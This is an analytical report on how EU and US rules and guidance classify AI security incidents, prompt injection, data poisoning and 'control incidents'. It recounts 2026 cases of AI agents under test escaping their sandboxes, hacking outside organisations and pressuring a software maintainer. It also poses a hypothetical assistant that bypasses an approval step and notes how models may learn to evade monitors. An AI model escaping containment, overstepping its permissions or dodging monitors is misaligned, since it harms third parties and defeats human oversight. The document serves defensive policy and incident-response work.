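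CEN-CENELEC mostly avoid the problem by defining prompt injection separately. Their definition of indirect prompt injection depends on whether the attacker means to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use", so nobody has to decide whether the model made a mistake. This seems the best solution so far, but it does not yet settle the question. The two standards bodies put the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard in January 2027. Following it would create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, points out that the Commission's guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act.

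Several of the draft's terms can also apply to the same hidden instruction. The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while in use, whereas the Act's explanation mentions only training data. An email containing hidden instructions that an assistant retrieves from a mailbox, like the one in EchoLeak, could therefore be data poisoning, model evasion and indirect prompt injection at once. If it also extracted the assistant's system prompt, it would be a confidentiality attack as well.

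The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may exclude more than the word "mistake" does. It fits the applicant well enough, since the applicant is allowed to send in a CV but not to direct the ranking. But an employee who jailbreaks the company's own assistant is an authorised user, and arguably not a third party. The Act also covers wrong answers given with no attacker involved, which STRIDE could not accommodate. Paragraph 5 does not apply to them, but other parts of Article 15 require providers to declare how accurate their systems are and make them "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.

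Engineers may find this division artificial. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes, and that either may affect the model, its input or its training data. A badly scanned CV and a deliberately distorted one may expose the same weakness. The Act treats the first as a robustness problem and the second as a cybersecurity problem, and in many companies different people would deal with them.

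### Attacks and harms

The Act's definition of a serious incident has nothing to do with how the incident came about. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
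- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national authorities, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it falls to 10 days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure or for an infringement that affects people in several countries. A reportable incident need not involve an attacker. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime, and one example of indirect harm is a doctor giving the wrong treatment after relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical image.

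The definition also leaves out many successful attacks. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant send a contract to an outsider, nobody is hurt and no infrastructure fails. Harm to property seems unlikely too, because under the guidance that depends on whether the owner can still use the property, and the company still has its contract. A theft of applicants' personal details comes closer to meeting the definition, since data protection is a fundamental right. But the guidance would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A smaller leak might still have to be reported under data protection law.

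The guidance is less clear about attacks that do cause serious harm. It limits causation to cases where someone uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes users' unexpected errors. Someone who plants instructions in a CV is not a user in the ordinary sense, but hostile input is so common that a provider would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

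Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, already uses the traditional cybersecurity definition of an incident, which is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Essential services such as water and electricity suppliers must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The Commission's draft therefore limits AI Act reporting for AI systems in critical infrastructure to infringements of fundamental rights. If intruders used an AI system to black out a city, the incident would be reported under NIS2, while the AI Act would apply if the same system repeatedly cut power to low-income districts because it used a stand-in for household income.

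The two kinds of wording require different evidence from a provider. To meet Article 15(5), it needs tests against hostile inputs, checks on where its training data and models came from, and logs that might reveal an attack. To find serious incidents, it has to track what happens to patients, applicants and borrowers after the system gives its answer. A security team would rarely have that information, but the company using the system often would. The Act requires that company to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours.

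The duty to investigate can also conflict with a security team's first instinct to change a leaking system. A provider has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified logs. The guidance would still allow urgent repairs, but the provider would have to notify the authorities first and should keep a copy of whatever it replaced.

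### Breaches involving the largest models

The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure the cyber and physical security of their models. Here, "cybersecurity" mainly means preventing anyone from stealing or releasing the model, rather than preventing a stranger's email from fooling an assistant built on it.

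Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It sets the same deadlines for reporting deaths, damage to infrastructure and other harms as the rules for high-risk systems. It also adds another kind of event, a "serious cybersecurity breach", which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also report a breach if they suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model caused it. The breach need not have injured anyone or damaged anything.

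The code's examples of a breach are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The bracketed prefix covers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control without an intruder. Article 15(5) has no equivalent because it concerns outsiders who attack a system.

The table compares the three wordings, assuming that the assistant in the first two rows is high-risk and that the developer of its model has signed the code.

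| Event | Attack terms in Article 15(5) | Serious incident in Article 3 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter stops a hidden instruction in a CV | The kind of defence the provider should have | No report | No separate report |
| A hidden instruction gets one contract sent to an outsider | An attack the provider should have prepared for | Probably no report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
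| A recruitment system screens out candidates by ethnicity | No attack | Report within 15 days, or 2 if widespread | Report within 15 days if the model was involved |
| An intruder copies a leading model's weights | A confidentiality attack, but only if a high-risk system is involved | No report unless other harm follows | Report within 5 days |

The code also requires more explanation than a list of attacks would. The first report must include the chain of events that led to the incident. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also mention related patterns, such as data on near misses. The authorities may therefore learn of a blocked attack through the report on one that succeeded.

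### How standards turn terms into tasks

Article 15(5) does not specify how many hostile inputs a provider should test or what result is good enough. Standards have to supply those details. The process in the CEN-CENELEC draft resembles ordinary threat modelling, and Shostack's four questions would cover most of it. A provider describes the system and its assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result.

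The chapter on measures follows the statute closely. It has a part for each of the Act's five terms, and each part has sections for the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". This forms a grid much like the one Lockheed Martin's analysts drew for their kill chain. A separate part on threats to generative AI follows, but it has no such sections and is only about a page long, while data poisoning gets more than two pages. The testing chapter has sections on poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality, but none with prompt injection in its title. A provider of an AI assistant who works through the headings in order might therefore give the least attention to prompt injection, the attack the assistant is most likely to face.

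The draft acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all the risks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use alternatives if it justifies them in its technical documentation. For the recruitment assistant, the provider could explain that no filter reliably stops hidden instructions, so the assistant has no tool for sending files and cannot reject an applicant without human review.

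The draft standard defines an "incident" as an event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, or could do so. A provider that follows both the standard and the Act's reporting rules will therefore need to distinguish an "incident", which can be a near miss, from a "serious incident", which under the Act means actual harm.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already published a more general standard, EN 304 223. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) lists indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and weaknesses in how organisations manage data among the risks. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the standard has 13 principles across five stages of a system's life. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* explains that the standard sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems intended for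 real-world use, whether or not they are high-risk. The company could therefore apply the standard to its ordinary office assistant, which Article 15 does not cover, and could ask suppliers to meet it as a condition of purchase.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, has a wider scope than the Act. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting AI-enabled attacks. All the Act's attack terms belong under "Secure". The distinction between "Secure" and "Thwart" roughly matches the one between ATLAS and ATT&CK.

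The headings help a manager notice what a list of attacks on AI leaves out. A company that prepared only for Article 15(5) might protect its assistant from hidden instructions but still be unprepared for an AI-written email that persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank details. The headings also overlap. A mail filter that uses a language model belongs under "Defend", but it regularly processes hostile text, so the company also has to protect it under "Secure".

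### The Commission's planned investigations

The first major test of the Act's security duties may concern AI systems that carried out attacks. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. The proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November.

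None of the attack terms in Article 15(5) fits these events, because nobody poisoned or tricked the models. A hack that caused no serious harm might also fall outside the ordinary definition of a serious incident. The code of practice fits better because it covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, and both companies have signed it. The Commission's questions are more about risk management than technique. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments.

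The companies' best defence may be that the models were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who think the Act covers only models already on the market. The Act's wording supports this reading, since its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point.

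A Commission official told the press that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since an exemption for laboratory work is hard to justify once the work has damaged someone else's systems, but it is less clearly supported by the Act's wording. Article 2 withdraws the exemption for testing "in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition does not cover an accidental escape from a simulated environment.

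People familiar with the matter argued differently to Bloomberg, saying that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires developers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it. But it binds only developers of models that meet the Act's definition, so the companies could reply that the exemption stops Article 55 from applying. That reply would not work for any model already on sale when it was tested.

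The code of practice may offer the Commission an easier route. Signatories promise to update a model's safety report if a serious incident or near miss, involving that model "or a similar model", materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Both companies sell models that may well resemble the ones under test, so even if an unreleased model is exempt, its escape could oblige the developer to reconsider a model that customers already use. The code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, but the Commission could ask whether the companies had kept their promises. If it found that they had broken the Act itself, it could fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

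## US incident response: when the AI is the target and when it is the source

After the agent escapes that the European Commission plans to investigate, US agencies also faced the question of who should respond when an AI system itself does the damage. Incident response means noticing a problem, finding out how far it has spread, stopping it, repairing the damage and telling the people affected. Who does this work depends largely on how the organisation defines an incident. If a company classes a leaked contract as a security incident, its security team may be saving logs within the hour, whereas someone may just open a support ticket if the company classes the leak as a software mistake.

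Under US federal law, an event is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it violates, or is about to violate, the law or an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. Neither test requires an attacker; for example, an employee could break a security policy by accident.

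The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with private companies, adapted the first test for AI in a January 2025 playbook. Its definition covers events that jeopardise an AI system, "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system", or the information stored on either. It omits the test about policies. CISA had used an even narrower definition at its first AI exercise. SecurityWeek reports that, under that earlier definition, an incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. One stolen contract might not have counted, because the office assistant would have kept working as usual.

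In both definitions, the thing at risk is the AI or something that depends on it. If an AI agent breaks into another company's ordinary server, that company has had a cybersecurity incident, but there may be nothing wrong with the agent itself.

### Object and subject

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to include AI in the country's incident response standards. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories.

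| | AI as the object | AI as the subject |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | An adversary compromises the AI's security | Someone's use of the AI, or its malfunction, causes harm |
| Examples | Prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, a compromised supplier | Help with a bioweapon, state hacking through an AI service, hallucination, encouragement of self-harm |
| Planned guidance | Updates to cybersecurity incident response | New recommendations, particularly for national security and public safety |

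The "object" category is fairly uniform, because every incident in it has an adversary and a system to defend. The "subject" category includes both misuse of a working model and failures of the model itself. A company might respond to misuse by closing an account and calling the police, but it can't respond to a hallucination that way because there is no perpetrator.

The label also depends on whose incident it is. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would be a "subject" incident for Anthropic, since state hackers were misusing its model. For a government office they broke into, it was an ordinary intrusion, and staff had to replace stolen credentials whether or not an AI had carried it out. Nelson (2026) raised this difficulty at the same workshop in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. He described three roles for AI in an incident: victim, deceiver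 (as when it writes a convincing phishing email) and force multiplier (as when it runs a whole campaign). Only the victim role clearly fits the JCDC definition. Nelson asked what guidance ordinary response teams would need for an attack in which only the attacker used AI.

Sean McGregor, another speaker, sorted incidents into accidents, security and misuse, and argued that misuse becomes a security matter wherever guardrails exist. Someone who gets a hosted model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse has bypassed a control. Raunak and Cihon would classify the same person's use of the model to design a weapon as misuse. Under McGregor's rule, a developer can turn misuse into a security incident by adding a refusal. This matches ordinary computing, where reading a file is an intrusion only if somebody has restricted access to it.

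NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, dates from 2004 and has a predecessor from 1991. Its third revision, in 2025, ties incident response to the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, making it part of an organisation's whole security strategy. The next revision may divide along the lines proposed in May. NIST published a report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation. That description matches the guidance NIST and two other agencies issued in October. NIST has set no deadlines for the revision.

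### Where the usual response breaks down

When malicious software infects an office computer, a response team typically disconnects the machine, copies its disk for evidence, works out how the intruder got in, and reinstalls the system from a clean copy. Each of these steps is harder with an AI agent.

The first difficulty is noticing the problem, because ordinary monitoring covers networks, computers and user accounts. If the office assistant emails a contract to a stranger, the mail server records a permitted account sending a permitted message. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens inside the agent between a request and an action. Those records would include the prompts and documents the model used, and its tool calls.

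Disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent either. The assistant might run on a supplier's servers and act through the mail system, a document store and an accounting service, each of which has issued it a credential. Unplugging the employee's laptop would not cut off any of this access. Participants therefore proposed containing an agent by revoking its credentials and permissions wherever they apply. A company can do that quickly only if it already has a list of them.

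Investigators may then be unable to reproduce the incident, because a model's replies vary and its developer may have updated it since. A later test in which the assistant behaves properly is weak evidence of what it did during the incident, so the original records matter more than they would for most software. But saving every prompt and document also creates a large store of confidential material, and the workshop did not resolve this conflict.

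Much of the evidence may also belong to other companies. The company that makes the model, the cloud provider and the reseller may each hold some of the logs, and the customer may have no contractual right to see them. Participants recommended contract terms on audits, evidence and incident notification. These would help large customers more than small ones, which usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms.

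Robert Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to answer this question in advance: "what can you isolate without breaking production?" For the office assistant, they might turn off sending but leave search on. He also wants them to estimate the consequences of doing nothing, since responders who don't know what depends on an agent may be afraid to stop it.

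Responders can also make the opposite mistake and stop too much. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, considers this likely when they cannot tell how far an incident has spread. In its guide to AI incident response, the institute argues that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with reasoning nobody can observe and behaviour nobody can control. It proposes judging AI systems by their observability (whether staff can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). The guide does not list best practices. It is for senior managers and policymakers as well as response teams, which makes sense because a response team cannot add a shutdown mechanism during an emergency.

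The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes from an industry project to prepare security defenders for changes in their work. It treats AI incidents as an extension of a security team's existing duties. This approach suits incidents such as a stolen model or a prompt injection, but a security team may be less able to judge whether a misleading answer to a customer counts as an incident.

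### Agents under test reach outside systems

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure that month. The company did not know whose AI was involved. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It replaced the credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement, as it would have done after a human break-in.

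Hugging Face also used AI to investigate, with more than 17,000 recorded events to sort through. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. SANS, a security training organisation, has since added this problem to a self-check in which companies assess whether they could switch to a model they control if their provider refused to help during an incident.

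Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as several of its own models, including one it had never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately removed, and the models had gone looking for the test answers. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity on its side. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report that Hugging Face published later in July, with contributions from OpenAI. In its updates, OpenAI said that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners.

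More cases became public over the following three months. The table draws mainly on Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Developer | Who was affected | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and account holders on four other services, in July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
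| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Meta | One company, which Meta has not named | Meta confirmed a press report in August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI | An Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
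| OpenAI | US government websites, where agents read public data in unexpected ways | OpenAI announced it on 25 September |
| Apparently OpenAI | The US Education Department's civil rights office, where an attempted hack failed | The research lab Transluce reported it on 25 September |
| Not established | Library and Archives Canada, where attempts in May and June apparently failed | Transluce reported it on 28 September |
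| Anthropic | A Philadelphia police website, which received a false tip about a murder on 18 July | Anthropic announced it on 9 October |
| Anthropic | A software maintainer on GitHub, whom a model pressed to approve malware | Anthropic announced it on 23 October |

These events differ greatly in seriousness. The police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the Australian government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. OpenAI's review covered far more than the cases in the table. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of ways its models might have affected them.

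The developer was the first to make the case public in only four of the table's ten rows. In the others, a victim, a government, journalists or Transluce did so first. The Australian case took 14 weeks to become public, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had been too slow to reveal it. The table gives dates of publication, so some victims may have known earlier.

The cases also differ in how much the AI did to get out. OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their models' hacks of other companies to test environments that somebody had left connected to the internet by mistake. Industry critics blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies concerned. That criticism is fair, but the models' behaviour still needs examining, because developers want to know what their models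 do when they find a connection left open by mistake.

### Guidance for control incidents

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. Their central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term executive agencies must now use for AI. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, as in CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

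The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI is the source of the harm, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The harm in a control incident need not involve computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment. Another example is an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error, so a developer whose misconfigured test let a model onto the internet could not cite the mistake to argue that no control incident had occurred.

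An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If a prompt injection or a planted back door produced the action, it counts as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident.

This exclusion is sensible because separating the two kinds of incident helps responders decide what to do next. An attacker who sends hostile text can send more of it, so responders have to find the text, block its source and look for other victims. If nobody told the agent to do what it did, there is no such text to find. The cause may be the model's training, and other copies of the model may be doing the same thing.

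But an instruction can be broad enough that people could disagree about what it allows. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software in a test, but not to attack Hugging Face. Their break-in easily fits the definition because they defeated the controls that set the test's limits. It would be harder to classify an agent that had permission to attack "the target network" but misidentified it.

The ten practices fall into five phases.

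| Phase | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; limit their network connections to an approved list; build ways to stop them quickly; assess the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | Watch the model, the software around it, the computers and the network; keep agents away from the logs; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds |
| Respond | Stop the affected runs and pause similar agents; save the model, its environment and its logs; revoke any credentials it reached |
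| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies; fix the weaknesses the agent used; check that every control works before restarting |
| Report | Tell affected parties; meet legal reporting duties; share details voluntarily with the government and, where appropriate, the public |

A security manager would recognise most of this, since the agencies based it on SP 800-61 and the Cybersecurity Framework, and limiting access is also standard advice for human staff. The main change is that the agencies tell operators to assume that agents under test "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also warn that a model's output may contain an attack on the system monitoring it, so operators should test the monitors too. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (July 2026) similarly adapts ATT&CK to treat the company's own AI as a possible insider.

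The advice on evidence differs most from ordinary practice. The agencies advise operators to keep the model's weights, intermediate versions from its training, and records of actions that the agent attempted but the controls rejected. A rejected tool call might show what the agent was trying to do before it found another way. When one AI model helps investigate another, the agencies recommend checking its findings with people and with models from a different family, so that investigators do not depend on a model closely related to the one they are investigating.

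Before restarting, operators should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them to see which get through. This partly addresses the concern raised at the workshop about incidents that nobody can reproduce. If investigators have a complete record of what the model did, they don't need it to make the same choices again.

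For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which should not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make similar behaviour harder to detect later. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor detects it leaving the test environment, the model may learn to leave in ways the monitor misses instead of learning to stay inside. The ordinary response cycle does not have this problem, because reinstalling an office computer does not change how the malware behaves in future.

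The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices are particularly for agents that are not yet on sale and have "reduced safeguards". Companies that only use agents can apply them too, but some would cost far more than an AI office assistant justifies. An ordinary employer cannot save the weights of a model it rents, and has little reason to plant decoys for an assistant that only replies to suppliers. Access limits, good logs and a quick way to switch the assistant off would still be worth having.

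### Three ways to send the wrong contract

Suppose that in each of the following cases the office assistant sends a confidential contract to an outsider.

In the case of the hidden instruction, a supplier's email contains text telling the assistant to attach the contract, and it does so.

In the case where the assistant acts on its own initiative, an employee asks it to get a supplier to agree to a lower price by Friday. Company policy requires a manager's approval before any contract goes to an outsider. Without anyone suggesting it, the assistant sends the supplier a rival's contract to strengthen its case, using a route that avoids the approval step.

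In the case of plain error, the employee asks the assistant to send a client its contract. The assistant confuses two clients with similar names and sends the wrong contract.

| | Hidden instruction | Own initiative | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Incident | Incident, because it broke a security policy | Incident if a security policy covers it |
| JCDC playbook | Incident | Unclear | Unclear |
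| NIST's May proposal | AI as object | AI as subject | AI as subject, on most readings |
| October guidance | Not a control incident | Control incident, if significant | Probably not a control incident |
| Likely responders | Security team | Security team and the model's developer | The team that runs the assistant, with legal or privacy staff |

The playbook's answers are unclear because of the words "without lawful authority". A stranger who steals a contract plainly has none. The assistant had permission to open the contract and send mail, but that permission may not have covered sending this file to this person. A company could reasonably say that it never authorised such a disclosure, in which case all three would count. It could also argue that the definition was meant for intruders.

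Raunak and Cihon's categories don't quite cover accidental errors. They describe the "object" category as adversarial compromise of an AI's security properties, and the "subject" category as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". If an AI mistakenly shows a contract to the wrong client, confidentiality is lost without an adversary, so the incident fits neither description. Their working definition of a "subject" incident requires only that an AI's use or malfunction caused harm, which seems the better test.

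The October definition is also harder to apply here than it looks. Read literally, the error was uninstructed, because nobody told the assistant to send the wrong client's contract, and it probably broke an implicit policy. The better reading is that the assistant stayed within its task and did it badly, while a control incident requires it to leave the task or escape oversight. An agent that deleted a company's main database by mistake would be harder to exclude, since the action would certainly be significant and the agent might well have had no reason to access the database.

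The October definition also causes trouble when a supplier with no hostile intent writes, "It would help us to see what your other suppliers charge," and the assistant responds by sending a rival's contract. The supplier is not the operator, and it would be a stretch to call a polite request adversarial, so the action looks uninstructed even though the assistant was doing what someone had asked. If the supplier had written the same sentence hoping to fool the assistant, the action would count as instructed.

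The last row of the table is inferred from what each case needs, because none of the definitions assigns a team. If a hidden instruction caused the incident, the security team would look for the same text in other mailboxes. If the assistant acted on its own initiative, only the model's developer could examine its training, and the company might share the details with NIST and the NSA. If the cause was a plain error, the company would mostly need to apologize to two clients and check how the assistant matches names to files.

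In the first hour, though, the three responses would be almost identical. The company would stop the assistant from sending mail, save its logs, ask the recipient to delete the file and check which other files had gone out.

### Unknown causes and absent victims

Responders may not know for some time which of the three cases they are dealing with. An identity-security specialist at BeyondTrust raised this objection in an article the company sponsored. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary, he argued that an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident happens. An investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions to work from, and so should ask whose credentials the agent used before asking why it used them.

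The advice also suits BeyondTrust's business. In June, BeyondTrust's *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026) announced a product that controls what AI agents may do on a company's computers and records "with what authority" they acted. The objection is still a good one, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether it was facing criminals with a jailbroken commercial model, criminals with an unrestricted one, or something else, but it fixed the weaknesses and replaced its credentials anyway. Only OpenAI had the records to show that nobody had ordered the attack.

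Intent can be hard to infer even from a complete log. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks in response to some 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten per request. No person typed most of the actions in such a log, and nearly all of them are presumably harmless steps towards what the user wanted. An investigator who finds an unexpected action has to work out whether it came from the user's request, from something the agent read or from neither. This requires a record of the text the agent read. The hidden instruction in the supplier's email may be obvious if the office assistant's logs include that email, but the investigator won't see it if they record only outgoing messages.

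The other main criticism is that the October guidance leaves people harmed by an escaped agent exposed. Ariel Parnes argues this in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026). He is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that helps organisations investigate and respond to attacks, so he has an interest in persuading potential victims that they need more help. He has a point, since the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents. A company in Hugging Face's position would learn from the ten practices what a responsible developer ought to do, but not how to work out whose agent was in its systems.

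Under the guidance, developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' response teams. The practices are voluntary, so victims cannot require developers to follow them. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, which could give victims some leverage in court.

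Congress has considered firmer rules. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Senator Edward Markey introduced another in September that would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, but the board would have no power to regulate. Companies can use SANS's self-check to see whether their own response plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers.

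The agencies deal with unknown intent by allowing the categories to overlap. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company has caused a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the company. The operator must first meet its ordinary legal duties to report a cybersecurity incident, and then decides what to share about the agent's behaviour. A company that discovers a stranger has its contract could likewise begin with its usual security response, and bring in the model's developer once it had used the logs to rule out a hidden instruction.

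Overlap is less helpful for the contract that went to the wrong client, which may belong to neither category. NIST has committed only to considering a Part B for malfunctions, and the workstream behind it prioritizes national security and public safety. Until Part B is published, an employer would have to adapt SP 800-61 on its own or treat the leak as if an employee had attached the wrong file.

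## Safety or security: the renaming of government AI institutes

Security usually concerns harm that someone intends, while safety concerns harm from any cause. If an AI assistant sends a contract to the wrong client, the damage may be the same as if a stranger had used a hidden instruction to steal it, but many specialists would call only the theft a security problem. Since 2025, the British and US governments have both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes that test advanced AI models. Critics feared that the institutes would also drop their work on harms that involve no attacker.

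### Where researchers draw the line

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes AI safety from AI security by their threat models. Security researchers mostly assume a deliberate adversary, while many safety researchers look for flaws that could cause accidental harm. A measure can therefore improve safety without providing security. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces accidental harm, but a determined attacker can get round it. The fields also overlap, because a successful attack may make a model do what its developers trained it not to do.

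*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the terms more strictly, assigning unintentional harm to safety and intentional harm to security. The assistant that sends a supplier a rival's contract on its own initiative does not clearly fit either category, because no person intended the harm, but it was not a slip like confusing two clients either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) would probably call it a security problem, because its definition of AI security includes containing "potentially malicious AI agents", along with protecting model weights and testing whether models make cyberattacks easier. It says the term's meaning has shifted dramatically within a decade.

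Chinese uses one root, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate Chinese terms and uses the renaming of the British institute to show that English speakers do not treat the two words as interchangeable. British officials chose the new word carefully, but they also insisted that the institute's work would stay the same.

### The new names and the official reasons

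| Date | Old name | New name | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | To reflect a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | To stop limiting innovators with "censorship and regulations" |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium, its US partner body | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | To encourage innovation and expand measurement |
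| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | None specific to the center, but it followed an order to replace the term "AI" |

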